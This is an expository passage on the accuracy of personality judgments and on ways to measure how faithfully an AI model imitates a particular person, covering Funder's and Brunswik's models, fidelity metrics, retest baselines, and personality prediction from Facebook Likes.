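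The model also predicts that a skilled judge needs a target who is easy to read, because skill at noticing and interpreting evidence helps little when there is hardly any. *Reassessing the good judge of personality* (Rogers and Biesanz, 2019) tested this in four large samples. It found that good judges did exist, but their advantage was strong only when they judged people who were easy to read.

### Good traits and good information

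Some traits, such as talkativeness, are easier to judge because people show them openly. *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions* reported distinctive accuracy of 0.16 for easily observed characteristics and 0.08 for hard-to-observe ones. Judges' ratings also followed the average person's profile about twice as closely for the hard-to-observe characteristics (0.85 against 0.43). Judges seem to fall back on their idea of the average person when they can't observe a trait.

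Traits that carry praise or blame are also hard to judge because people hide behaviour that would make them look unkind and display behaviour that makes them look good, so observers see fewer genuine signs. This may be partly why even close informants agree poorly about agreeableness, whereas Connelly and Ones found that intimacy helped raters a great deal with less visible traits such as emotional stability. Honesty is hard to judge for both reasons, since it is rarely tested where others can see and almost everyone wants to appear honest.

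More information usually helps, though how much a judge needs depends on the trait. In one study Funder describes, judges could form a somewhat accurate view of extraversion, conscientiousness and intelligence after five seconds, but needed at least several minutes for neuroticism, openness and agreeableness. The kind of information also matters. In another study, participants listened to recorded interviews about either the speaker's thoughts and feelings or the speaker's daily activities. People who heard about thoughts and feelings formed impressions closer to those held by the speakers themselves and their close friends. Ten years of messages about trains and shopping may therefore not reveal more about Ruth than a two-hour interview about her life. Park's team tested the effect of quantity separately by shortening their interview transcripts.

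Psychologists call situations like Funder's party weak, because different people do different things in them, and situations like his bus ride strong, because rules or social pressure make almost everyone act alike. Weak situations are usually more informative. Wall, Taylor and colleagues (2018) report in *Looking at the same interaction and seeing something different* that Letzring found people judged each other more accurately after chatting freely than after a structured debate.

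Wall and colleagues suspected this was too simple, because a structured task may bring out a particular trait. They had 20 students hold two getting-to-know-you conversations and then a negotiation with the second partner. They expected the negotiation to reveal openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism, and found that judgments of conscientiousness became more accurate. The negotiation always came last, so longer acquaintance may have contributed.

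A strong situation can also reveal a lot about the few people who resist it. Suppose 30 in 100 teachers who care deeply about honest marking would refuse the head teacher, compared with 3 in 100 who care little. Giving in would then reveal little about how much a teacher cares, since most of both groups do it. But teachers who care deeply would be ten times as likely to refuse as those who care little.

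### The lens model

Funder's stages show where a judgment can go wrong, but they don't include a way to measure how much each problem reduces accuracy. An older framework helps measure this. Egon Brunswik, building on an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider, compared the evidence between a judge and an object to a lens. The judge can't see the object directly, only cues that are imperfectly related to it.

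*Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a 1955 study by Kenneth Hammond. Ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four cues, which were features of the patients' responses to inkblots. The median correlation between the estimates and the patients' scores on an IQ test was 0.47. Hammond also measured how strongly each cue was related to the test scores (its ecological validity) and to each clinician's estimates (its cue utilisation). Comparing the two shows whether a clinician is being misled by relying heavily on a cue with little validity.

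The lens equation combines these relationships. A researcher fits two formulas to the same cues, each a weighted sum. One predicts the criterion, Yₑ, and the other predicts the judge's rating, Yₛ. In the form that *Determinants of linear judgment* presents,

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

- rₐ, called achievement, is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the criterion.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the criterion and the first formula's predictions. It measures how much the cues reveal about the trait.
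- Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the second formula's predictions. It measures how consistently the judge applies a rule.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It measures how well the judge's weighting of the cues matches their real value.
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is above zero if, for instance, the judge picks up something valid that the researcher didn't include among the cues.

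Suppose a language model rates how much each of 200 teachers worries, and the researcher counts cues such as requests for reassurance in their messages. If Rₑ is 0.6, Rₛ is 0.9, G is 0.8 and C is 0, achievement is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.43. Weighting the cues perfectly (G = 1) would raise it to 0.54, and adding perfect consistency (Rₛ = 1) would raise it to 0.60. Any further improvement would require better cues. If C were 0.2 and the other starting values stayed the same, achievement would be about 0.50, and the researcher should look for information the language model used that the list of cues left out.

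A low Rₑ therefore points to a problem with relevance or availability, and a low G to one with detection or utilisation. A low Rₛ can mean that the judge responds inconsistently to the same evidence, as people often do. Language models can too, and averaging several answers to the same prompt should help. The equation can't distinguish a cue that the judge missed from one that the judge saw and dismissed, since neither has any weight in the judge's formula. It also needs many cases, so to apply it to Ruth alone, a researcher would have to use many occasions or questions from her life instead of many people.

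### Objections to Funder's model

Situationists are psychologists who think circumstances explain behaviour better than personality does. They argue that a judge has little to be accurate about, because people behave inconsistently and traits predict behaviour poorly, with correlations no higher than about 0.40. W. W. Norton's *Wrapping It Up*, the summary of Funder's chapter, gives his replies. A correlation of 0.40 is more useful than it sounds, since in the simplified case described earlier it would put 70 people in every 100 in the correct half. Many well-known effects of situations are no larger. Traits also don't require people to act the same way everywhere. Ruth may talk more at a party than in a library and still be quieter than most people in both. These replies defend broad traits well, but they give less support to a precise prediction of what Ruth will do on a particular afternoon.

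Another complaint is that the model relabels what it should explain. A good target is someone whom others judge accurately, so it is true by definition that others judge good targets accurately. But the model makes at least one testable prediction, that skilled judges should stand out mainly when the target is readable, and the findings of Rogers and Biesanz support it.

The claim that all four stages are necessary is too strong if it covers every correct judgment. In Lewis's study, the students' ratings followed the average person's profile much more closely than what was distinctive about their partner, with coefficients of 0.77 and 0.13. Much of what they got right could have come from knowing about people in general. Lewis points out that Funder's model was meant to describe only how people form accurate judgments. It would be safer to limit the model further, to accuracy that comes from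 evidence about the particular person being judged.

The stages are also hard to observe separately in people. A researcher can film what Ruth did and ask her colleague what he concluded, but mostly can't see what he noticed in between. With an AI model, the researcher controls every word of the prompt, which makes the stages easier to separate.

### Finding the fault in an AI model

Funder wrote about human judges, so applying his stages to AI is an analogy. Suppose a lazy former pupil asks Ruth for a glowing reference. Ruth would refuse, but a model built from her messages writes one. The mistake could have arisen at any of the four stages, and each needs a different fix.

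The archive may contain nothing relevant. Perhaps Ruth discussed the governor's son only in person, and nothing else in ten years of messages tested her honesty. Someone who knows her can check by searching the archive for evidence that would let a careful stranger work out the answer. If there is none, a larger language model won't help, and the builder needs to interview Ruth or her former colleagues. This problem is probably common with deep values, because everyday records seldom cover situations that test them.

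Even if the archive contains the evidence, the prompt may not include it. Ruth might have written to her sister, "he wanted the boys mark put up. told him no". A search for passages about references could easily miss that message. The builder can check which passages the system retrieved, add the missing message by hand and run the question again. If the model now refuses, retrieval was at fault. Retrieval may have helped with the opinions of Guo's volunteer for a similar reason, since the volunteer's archive could already have held the evidence.

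A model can also fail to use a message that is in the prompt, especially among forty others about the bakery. To check for this, the builder can delete the message and see whether the answers change. If they don't, the model wasn't using it. The builder can then give the model only that message and the question. If the model now answers correctly, it probably missed the message before because of the other material, and a shorter prompt may be enough to fix the problem.

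If the model still gets the answer wrong when it is given the message, it has probably misread the evidence. It may be relying on a stereotype of the kindly retired teacher who helps every pupil. The builder can test this with two separate edits. The first keeps the refusal but makes Ruth a thirty-year-old estate agent. The second keeps her a retired teacher but has her agree to raise the mark. If the first edit changes the model's answer and the second doesn't, the answer depends more on her age and job than on what she did.

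A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the builder should run every version many times and compare how often each one refuses. The tests also need several questions about honesty, since a model could get one right by chance.

### Where the comparison with human judges fails

These checks work best when the evidence is in the prompt. Fine-tuning spreads what a model learns from Ruth's messages across its parameters, so the builder has no passage to delete, and there is no clear distinction between overlooking a message and misreading it. The builder would instead have to retrain the model without certain messages and compare the results, which is slower and more expensive.

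Human judges can also go looking for evidence. A friend who wonders whether Ruth is honest can ask her an awkward question and watch her face. A model that only reads an archive can't do this, although an AI interviewer can ask follow-up questions. Observing without taking part may have some advantages, though. Wall's team found that people who observed conversations judged conscientiousness and openness better than those who took part in them.

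The choice of language model may matter more than the research on people suggests. That research found small differences between human judges mainly in face-to-face meetings. A language model reading a transcript is closer to someone watching a recording, and people who judged others' thoughts from recordings differed more. Language models may also vary more in skill than the students in these experiments did.

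Finally, Funder's chain ends with a judgment, but a model of Ruth has to speak or act as she would. Even if the model correctly describes her as someone who would turn the pupil down, it might write the glowing reference anyway because its training has made it agreeable. A builder can test for this by having the model first predict in the third person what Ruth would do, and then write her reply. If the prediction is right but the reply is wrong, more evidence about Ruth is unlikely to fix the problem.

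## How should a fidelity score be calculated?

Suppose a researcher has chosen a criterion, put a hundred held-out questions to Ruth and collected the model's predictions of her answers. The researcher can turn the two lists of answers into a score in several ways, and the same model can look excellent under one and useless under another. The formulas below count every question equally, so a question about crosswords matters as much as one about honesty.

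### Five measures

**Exact match** is the simplest:

exact match = number of predictions identical to the target's answers / number of questions

Exact-match accuracy, the share of questions on which the model predicts the person's exact answer, suits questions whose answers have no order, such as which religion someone belongs to. On a rating scale, it ignores how close a prediction is. If the person answers 5, a prediction of 4 earns no more than a prediction of 1. The score also depends on how many options each question has. On average, random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right, but only a fifth of questions with five options.

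**Scaled accuracy** gives credit for near misses. It starts from the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average gap between prediction and answer:

scaled accuracy = 1 − MAE / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins" built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. It calculated accuracy as 1 minus the size of the error divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Poor predictions can score well because few errors span the whole scale. A model that always answers 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 never scores below 0.5.

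A low average error doesn't show that a model can tell people apart. Park and colleagues fine-tuned language models that predicted people's choices in money games with an average error of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for a method that predicted the average choice every time. The models achieved the lower error by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

**Correlation across people** takes one question and asks whether the models put people in the right order:

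r = Σ(mᵢ − m̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here mᵢ is the prediction for person i, tᵢ is that person's own answer, and m̄ and t̄ are the averages. This measure ignores errors in level and spread, so adding a point to every prediction, or halving all the differences between predictions, leaves r unchanged. It also needs many targets. *Accuracy in Judging Others’ Personalities* warns that such correlations are unstable when a study has only a few targets. Nobody can calculate one for Ruth alone.

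**Correlation across questions** applies the same formula to one person, with i standing for a question instead of a person. It measures how well the model predicts which statements Ruth agrees with more than others. But people tend to agree with the same statements. Most agree more strongly that they are reliable than that they start quarrels, so a model can score well with little information about Ruth.

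The two correlations can differ greatly in the same data. When Park and colleagues gave a language model people's interviews, its predictions of the Big Five traits correlated with the participants' own scores at 0.83 across the five traits of each person, but at 0.56 across people for each trait. For the money games, the figures were 0.48 and 0.11. Predicting larger amounts for the games that tend to bring them out is enough to raise the first figure, but it doesn't help identify the generous players. Peng and colleagues point out that calculating correlations across people makes their results look much worse than those of Park's team.

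**The Brier score** is for models that state a probability for each possible answer. For one question,

Brier score = Σ(pₖ − oₖ)²

where pₖ is the probability the model gives to option k, and oₖ is 1 for the option the target chose and 0 for the others. The researcher then averages over questions, and lower is better. Suppose Ruth answers "no" to a yes-or-no question. A model that gave "no" a 90% chance scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, one that gave it 60% scores 0.32, and one that gave it 10% scores 1.62. Exact match would treat the first two as equally good. The Brier score also suits people who don't always give the same answer. If Ruth would say "no" on seven days out of ten, a model gets the best score in the long run by stating 70%.

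Honest probabilities can still contain no information about the individual. If 70% of people say "no", a model that gives everyone a 70% chance of saying "no" is perfectly calibrated, which means that its stated probabilities match how often things happen. Researchers therefore compare the score with that of a reference forecast:

Brier skill score = 1 − model's Brier score / reference's Brier score

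Park and colleagues tested 200 participants, using the sample's own spread of answers as the reference. The model given only demographic facts was well calibrated but had a skill score of just 0.03. The skill score was 0.28 when the model was given interviews and survey answers.

### When accuracy and correlation disagree

Peng and colleagues studied, among other outcomes, how much people felt a lack of control. Across people, twins given only demographic facts correlated at 0.105 with their human counterparts, while twins given all the survey answers correlated at 0.555. But scaled accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907, so the average error fell from 10.8% of the scale to 9.3%.

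The paper explains this with two people of similar background, who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Their demographic twins both answer 3, so each is off by one point. Their fuller twins answer 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but correctly show which person feels less in control.

Which of these matters depends on what the model is for. A charity that has time to phone only ten of its two hundred elderly clients needs to know who feels most helpless, so the fuller twins would be far more useful. A doctor who wants to know how helpless Ruth feels would gain little from them. Errors in level are easier to repair. If a researcher has some real answers and finds that the predictions run a point too high, subtracting a point fixes them, but no such adjustment would help twins that give similar people the same answer.

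### Cronbach's components

Psychologists ran into these problems when they studied how accurately people judge others. In the early 1950s, they often scored a judge by adding up the squared differences between the judge's ratings and the judged people's own answers. In 1955, Lee Cronbach showed that this total mixes four kinds of accuracy. His critique helped lead psychologists to largely abandon the subject for a long time.

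- **Elevation** is whether the judge's ratings are right on average, over all people and questions.
- **Differential elevation** is whether the judge knows who gives higher answers in general.
- **Stereotype accuracy** is whether the judge knows which questions get higher answers from people in general.
- **Differential accuracy** is whether the judge knows that a particular person is unusually high or low on a particular question, after allowing for that person's general level and the question's.

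In a made-up example, Ruth and Alan rate two statements from 1 to 5, and a model predicts the same answers for both of them.

| | "I am punctual" | "I enjoy parties" |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's answer | 5 | 2 |
| Alan's answer | 2 | 3 |
| Model's prediction for each | 4 | 3 |

The squared errors are 1 and 1 for Ruth and 4 and 0 for Alan, an average of 1.5. Cronbach's method splits this average exactly into four components. The predictions average 3.5 and the answers average 3, so elevation contributes 0.5² = 0.25. Ruth's answers are half a point above the overall average and Alan's are half a point below, but the predictions don't reflect this difference, so differential elevation contributes another 0.25. Stereotype accuracy contributes no error, because the model correctly puts punctuality one point above parties. The remaining 1.0, two thirds of the total, comes from differential accuracy,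 because the predictions don't reflect that Ruth is the punctual one and Alan is the one who likes parties.

The four parts need different fixes. Shifting all the predictions down by half a point would remove the elevation error, but removing the largest part would require better information about Ruth and Alan.

Park and colleagues used a related method to explain why interviews led to larger errors than surveys in predicting personality (an MAE of 0.57 against 0.49). Both were equally good for predicting which of a person's traits were high and which were low, but the model given interviews exaggerated the differences between each person's traits and was further off about their overall level.

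### Normative and distinctive accuracy

Cronbach's components describe a judge's performance across a group of targets. Later psychologists, including Michael Furr and Jeremy Biesanz, developed ways to measure normative and distinctive accuracy separately within a single profile of answers. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* explains that the two must be measured separately because most people resemble the average person.

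Suppose people's average answers to four questions are 4, 4, 2 and 3, while Ruth answers 5, 3, 2 and 4. One model returns the averages. Another starts from 3 on every question and adds Ruth's difference from the average.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Ruth | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Ruth minus average | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Averages model | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
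| Differences model | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The correlation between the averages model and Ruth is

r = 2.5 / √(2.75 × 5) ≈ 0.67

A correlation of 0.67 is respectable for a model that uses no information about her, but the differences model has the same correlation. Each model also gets one answer exactly right and is off by 0.75 points on average, so the two score the same on all the usual measures.

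Biesanz's Social Accuracy Model can. As *Who Did I Swipe On?* describes the procedure, the researcher first subtracts the average answer to each question from the target's answer, which leaves what is distinctive about the target. The researcher then uses both parts to predict the judge's ratings. In simplified form,

model's answer = constant + N × average answer + D × (target's answer − average answer) + error

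N measures normative accuracy and D measures distinctive accuracy. The averages model has an N of 1 and a D of 0, while the differences model has an N of 0 and a D of 1. A perfect model would have 1 for both. Four questions are far too few for a real study, since a couple of lucky guesses could change D a lot. Psychologists fit the formula to many judges, targets and questions together, which also shows how much N and D vary from one target to another.

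A high N helps a model guess Ruth's answers, but it is not evidence that the model has learned anything about her. It may also partly reflect flattery. *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions* notes that the average profile is typically highly desirable. So a language model that describes everybody as kind, reliable and calm would score well on N.

D depends on whose average the researcher subtracts. If it is the average of all adults, telling a model that Ruth is a retired teacher will help it predict how she differs from that average, and D will rise. Subtracting the average of retired teachers would make D stricter, because only her differences from other retired teachers would count.

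### Baselines

A score means little without a baseline to compare it with. The lowest baseline is chance, the score from answering at random. Random guessing matched 35% of people's answers to the 150 questions Park and colleagues used from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. A model can easily beat chance by favoring popular answers.

Predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone matched 59.3% of answers. This baseline requires real answers from other people but no information about the target. The baseline should also suit the measure. The best constant guess is the most common answer for exact match, the median for MAE, and the mean for squared error.

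A third baseline is a language model given only demographic facts, such as the target's age, sex and politics. In the same study it matched 60.4%. If a model given Ruth's interview did no better, the interview would have added nothing useful beyond her demographics.

The remaining baseline is the same language model with no information about the target, which Peng and colleagues call an "empty persona". Its scaled accuracy was 0.734, compared with 0.748 for the twins that had people's survey answers and 0.629 for random responses. The survey answers added only 0.014, so reporting 0.748 alone could give the false impression that the twins represented individuals well.

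Statistical predictors are a harder test. In Park's study, one such method learned from other participants' answers and used each target's other survey answers. It matched 72.6% of the target's answers, almost the same as the language model's 72.8% with interviews and survey answers. The statistical method had an advantage because the language model had not seen other people's answers to the questions, but a builder who has those answers may not need a language model.

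Another way to allow for easy questions is Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often the model and the people each choose each option. Using interviews, Park and colleagues' model matched 67% of people's answers about politics and 66% of their descriptions of themselves, such as their health and happiness. Kappa was 0.28 for politics and 0.45 for the self-descriptions, so after correcting for chance, the model did considerably better on the self-descriptions than on politics, even though the raw percentages were almost the same.

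### The retest ceiling

People don't always answer the same question the same way. When Park and colleagues repeated their questions two weeks later, participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Researchers often treat this retest agreement as a ceiling for the model's score, since it would be unreasonable to expect a model to match all of a person's first answers.

There are two common ways to rescale a score with it:

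ratio to retest = model's score / retest agreement

share of the gap = (model's score − baseline) / (retest agreement − baseline)

The table applies both to Park's figures, with the commonest answer as the baseline.

| Method | Answers matched | Ratio to retest | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | below zero |
| Commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic model | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
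| Interview and survey model | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A score of "92% as accurate as the person" is less impressive than it sounds, because the same calculation gives random guessing 44% and the demographic model 76%. The share of the gap gives a better idea of what the model has learned about individuals. On that scale, the interviews and surveys still make a large difference, while demographic facts add almost nothing beyond guessing the most common answer. Park and colleagues had planned to report the ratio, but their main text now gives the raw accuracy and the retest agreement side by side.

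The share of the gap depends heavily on the baseline, so a study has to state which baseline it uses. With random guessing as the baseline, the 67% would become 85%.

Retest agreement is also not a true upper limit on a model's accuracy. Suppose Ruth has an 80% chance of answering "yes" to a question on any given day. If her two answers are independent, they will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time, because only her answer varies, not the prediction. The ratio of the model's accuracy to her retest agreement can therefore exceed 100%, but that wouldn't make the model a better authority on Ruth than she is.

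### Correcting for unreliability

Inconsistent answers also weaken correlations. Psychologists have a standard correction for this, due to Charles Spearman:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the target's answers × reliability of the model's answers)

Reliability here is the correlation between two rounds of answers from the same source. In Park and colleagues' data, the interview-based model's predictions of Big Five scores correlated with participants' actual scores at 0.56 across people. The participants' scores correlated at 0.86 between two rounds two weeks apart, and the model's scores correlated at 0.98 between two runs. The corrected figure is 0.56 / √(0.86 × 0.98), or 0.61. Nearly all of the correction comes from inconsistency in the participants' answers, because the model was so consistent.

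The corrected figure estimates how well the consistent part of the model's predictions matches people's steady traits. It depends on strong assumptions, including that the inconsistencies are random and that the model's errors are unrelated to the errors in the target's answers. If Ruth was in a gloomy mood during both the interview and the questionnaire, a model built from the interview would predict some of the gloom in her questionnaire answers. The observed correlation would then already be too high, and the correction would raise it further.

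The correction also assumes that the retest measures only unreliability. People who repeat answers they remember look more reliable than they are, which makes the correction too small. People who have changed their minds look less reliable, which can make the correction too large.

Even when the assumptions hold, the corrected figure describes something nobody can observe. Someone who uses the model to predict Ruth's answer next Tuesday will get the uncorrected performance. Studies should report both figures, with the uncorrected one first. The formula doesn't apply to exact match, so for that measure studies should report the percentage of correct answers alongside the retest agreement.

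### How long to wait before the retest

The waiting time affects the ceiling because people both forget their answers and change. After ten minutes, Ruth would remember much of what she had said. After ten years, she might have changed her mind about immigration or lost her faith. As a rough guide, when memory plays no part,

retest correlation = reliability × stability

where stability is how closely people's real views at the two times correlate.

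People in Park's study seem to have changed little over the two weeks. Park and colleagues compared their results with estimates by Hout and Hastings, who used surveys repeated every two years to separate unreliability from real change. On 131 shared questions, the reliability estimates averaged 0.73, but the two-week correlations averaged 0.81. Real change would have lowered the two-week correlations below the reliability estimates. Memory of the first answers may have raised them instead, or people may have answered more consistently because the survey was online. Either way, the 79.5% is probably a demanding standard for the model.

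The model's score and its ceiling should cover the same interval, though. Participants gave their second answers two weeks after their first, but the model's main score is based on answers from the same round as the survey answers in its prompt. When Park and colleagues scored the model against the second round instead, its accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7%. If the most common answer still matched 59.3% of the time, the model's share of the gap would fall from 67% to about 56%. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points for the model given only survey answers and by 0.9 for the one given only interviews, perhaps because a person's passing mood and way of using the scale affect all the answers they give in one sitting.

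The problem could become much worse over longer periods. Suppose a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85 and people's views have a stability of 0.95 from one year to the next, with each year's changes independent. The retest correlation would be about 0.85 after two weeks but 0.85 × 0.95⁵, or 0.66, after five years. A model with a correlation of 0.60 on the day it was built would reach 71% of the two-week ceiling and 91% of the five-year ceiling. A company could therefore make its model look better by waiting longer to retest people. If Ruth's daughter wants to use the model in five years, she needs to know how well it would predict Ruth's answers then, and nobody can find that out on the day it is built.

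### An identification test

Another approach is to check whether Ruth's model is closer to Ruth than to other people. The researcher puts the same questions to a group of people, compares the model's answers with everyone's, and calculates

margin = average error against the other people − error against the target

A positive margin means the model resembles its target more than it resembles the other people. The researcher can also count how often a model's closest match is the right person. With fifty people, random guessing would be correct 2% of the time.

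This test separates the two models that tied earlier. Suppose Alan's answers to the four questions are 3, 5, 2 and 2. The averages model is off by 0.75 points for both Ruth and Alan, so its margin is zero. The differences model is off by 0.75 for Ruth and 1.75 for Alan, so its margin is one point.

The test result depends heavily on the comparison people. A model could pick Ruth out of a random group of adults because it knows she is an elderly woman who likes schools. Picking her out of fifty retired chemistry teachers would be much stronger evidence of fidelity. The questions matter too, because one unusual fact, such as owning a boat, may be enough to identify someone. The test can support an accuracy score but can't replace it, because a model can pass while being wrong in absolute terms, as the differences model was on three questions out of four.

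A related check is to compare a model's answers with generic predictions. Park and colleagues ran a generic language model with no personal information. Their demographic model agreed with it on 75% of answers, but with the real person on only 61%. The model with interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic model on 64% and with the person on 73%. Peng and colleagues' results were less encouraging. Their twins' answers differed from the empty persona's by an average of 17.5% of the scale, and from their human counterparts' by 25.2%.

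A stricter version uses the demographic model as the comparison. Park and colleagues' model matched the person on 73% of answers and the demographic prediction on 69%. When the participants answered a second time, their answers matched the demographic prediction only 60% of the time, so the model's answers were still closer to the stereotype than the participants' own.

### What a study should report

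No single number covers all this, but a short list would let readers judge most claims about fidelity:

- **The raw score**, with the formula, the number of people and questions, and a margin of error. The margin should allow for the choice of questions as well as people, since another hundred questions might have given a different result.
- **The baselines** on the same questions, which should include the commonest answer, a demographic model and the same language model with no personal information.
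- **Retest agreement** and the interval between the two rounds. If the study rescales its score, it should give the share of the gap and name the baseline.
- **Correlation across people** for each question, together with the spread of the predictions compared with the spread of real answers. In Park's study, the spread for the model with interviews and survey answers was 87% of the human one, and for the demographic model it was 70%.
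- **Distinctive accuracy or an identification margin**, with a description of the people used for comparison.

A family or company that has built only one model can't calculate a correlation across people. But it can get a rough baseline and run an identification test by asking twenty people of Ruth's age and background the same questions. Ruth should answer the questions twice, so that her second set of answers can go through the same test as the model's. If her second set doesn't match her first more closely than it matches any of the twenty other people's answers, the questions are too ordinary to show whether the model answers as she would.

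## How much of a personality shows in digital traces?

Researchers were measuring how accurately machines judged individuals years before language models could imitate anyone. They used digital traces, the records people leave when they use online services and devices. Ruth's traces would include the Facebook pages she has liked, the posts she has written and the log of her phone calls. Much of the research relies on one Facebook application, myPersonality. About 4.5 million people installed it between 2007 and 2012 to take psychological questionnaires, and many let researchers use their scores together with their Facebook data.

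### From Likes to a trait score

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) predicted personal characteristics from Facebook Likes. A Like is a click that endorses something, such as a band's page. The study covered 58,466 Americans, who averaged 170 Likes each.

The researchers first made a table with a row for each person and a column for each thing people had liked. A cell holds 1 if the person liked that thing and 0 otherwise. The people in this fragment are invented.

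| | Crosswords | Chess | Nightclubs | Music festivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bea | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carl | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The real table had 55,814 columns, and more than 99% of its cells were 0, which makes people hard to compare. A chess fan who has never liked a crossword page shares no Likes with Ruth, even if the two are very similar. Kosinski and colleagues therefore reduced the table with singular-value decomposition, which finds sets of pages that the same people tend to like and gives each person a score, called a component, for each set. They usually kept 100 components. Two would be enough for the fragment, one for puzzles and one for nightlife.

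The next step is a regression on people whose questionnaire scores the researchers already have:

predicted trait = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

The C's are a person's components, and α and the β's are the values that best fit the known scores. Suppose the formula for extraversion, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 3.2 − 0.5 × puzzles + 0.4 × nightlife. Ruth, with 1 for puzzles and 0 for nightlife, would get 2.7. Researchers can also keep many more columns and use a penalised method such as ridge regression.

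Finally, the researchers test the formula on people whose data wasn't used to fit it. Kosinski and colleagues split their sample into ten parts, fitted the formula to nine and predicted the tenth, repeating this until each part had been predicted. This prevents the formula from scoring well by memorising individuals. It doesn't make the questionnaire a better standard for judging the predictions, though, and nearly all of this research depends on questionnaires. *Predicting Individual Characteristics from Digital Traces on Social Media*, a review by Settanni, Azucar and Marengo, says that the field commonly uses much the same procedure. The review included only studies that used a valid self-report.

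The formula works without a theory of why liking a page correlates with a trait. Liking "Curly Fries" was one of the best predictors of high intelligence, for no obvious reason. Fewer than 5% of the users the study labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the predictions relied on popular pages that were each weak evidence.

Given one person from each group, the formula correctly identified which was which in 95% of cases for African Americans and white Americans, and in 85% for Democrats and Republicans. This is easier than labelling one person alone. The predictions of personality were less accurate. They correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and no more than 0.30 for the other three traits. Kosinski and colleagues point out that 0.43 is close to 0.50, the correlation between people's openness scores when they took the test twice.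 The comparison is fair, but the test was crude, with only 20 items for all five traits. For the other four traits, the predictions reached about half the retest figure.

### The computer and the spouse

The best-known result came two years later. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared predictions from Likes with ratings by Facebook friends. The 86,220 volunteers had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. The computer's predictions correlated with these self-ratings at 0.56, and the friends' ratings at 0.49. In Funder's simplified case, the computer would place 78 people in every 100 in the correct half, and the friends about 75.

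The computer's accuracy increased with the number of Likes. It needed 10 to match a work colleague, 70 to match a friend, 150 to match a relative and 300 to match a spouse. Computer models also agreed with each other more than human judges did. They predicted life outcomes, including health, politics and drug or alcohol use, better than the friends did, and in some cases better than people's self-ratings did.

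The study supports a narrower claim than "Facebook knows you better than your spouse does", though newspapers could reasonably summarise it that way. The friends rated the target on just ten items, two for each trait. Youyou and colleagues corrected the correlations for unreliability, but no such correction can recover information the form didn't collect. For example, a friend who knows that Ruth is orderly at school and untidy at home can't express that in two ratings.

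The computer also had an advantage in training. Its formula was based on thousands of other people's answers to the same questionnaire used to score it, so it captured how people with certain Likes usually describe themselves, while the friends had no such training. The study therefore shows that Likes can predict a self-description better than a friend's brief rating can, but it doesn't show that Likes reveal more about a person than a friend knows.

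The comparison with spouses is weaker still, because the figure for spouses came from an earlier meta-analysis of different couples who had answered different questionnaires. Three hundred Likes is also a lot, since half the people in Kosinski's sample had 68 or fewer, and 68 is about enough to match a friend.

High agreement between models is weak evidence, as it is between any judges with the same training. The life outcomes are better evidence, because they don't depend on how people rated their own traits. But Likes can predict an outcome without revealing much about personality. Kosinski and colleagues found that people who liked Hello Kitty tended to be high in openness and were also more likely to be Democrats. An openness score based partly on this Like will therefore contain some information about politics. It could then predict political attitudes better than a friend's rating of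 openness does, even if the friend is the better judge of openness.

### Why pooled results look worse

Later meta-analyses give lower figures for computers. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) found average correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Settanni and colleagues found an average of 0.34 for personality after removing studies that had largely reused the same participants, many of them from myPersonality. *Digital data and personality* (Hinds and Joinson, 2024) pooled 534 results from 42 studies and found an average of 0.30. It also pooled studies of human judges, covering 24,124 people. By these figures, people judge personality more accurately than computers do, with correlations from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness.

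This finding is compatible with that of Youyou and colleagues if a computer can match a friend's short rating under very good conditions but usually falls short of it. The friends in their study, at 0.49, were well within the range for human judges. Only the computer's result was unusual, and the study's methods help explain why. Their formula had far more people to learn from than most. Their questionnaire was long, which makes scores steadier and easier to predict. They also corrected for unreliability, which raises a correlation. The pooled average includes smaller studies and other kinds of data, including videos and smartphone records. It also compares computers and people who judged different targets, so it can't show which would be more accurate on the same ones.

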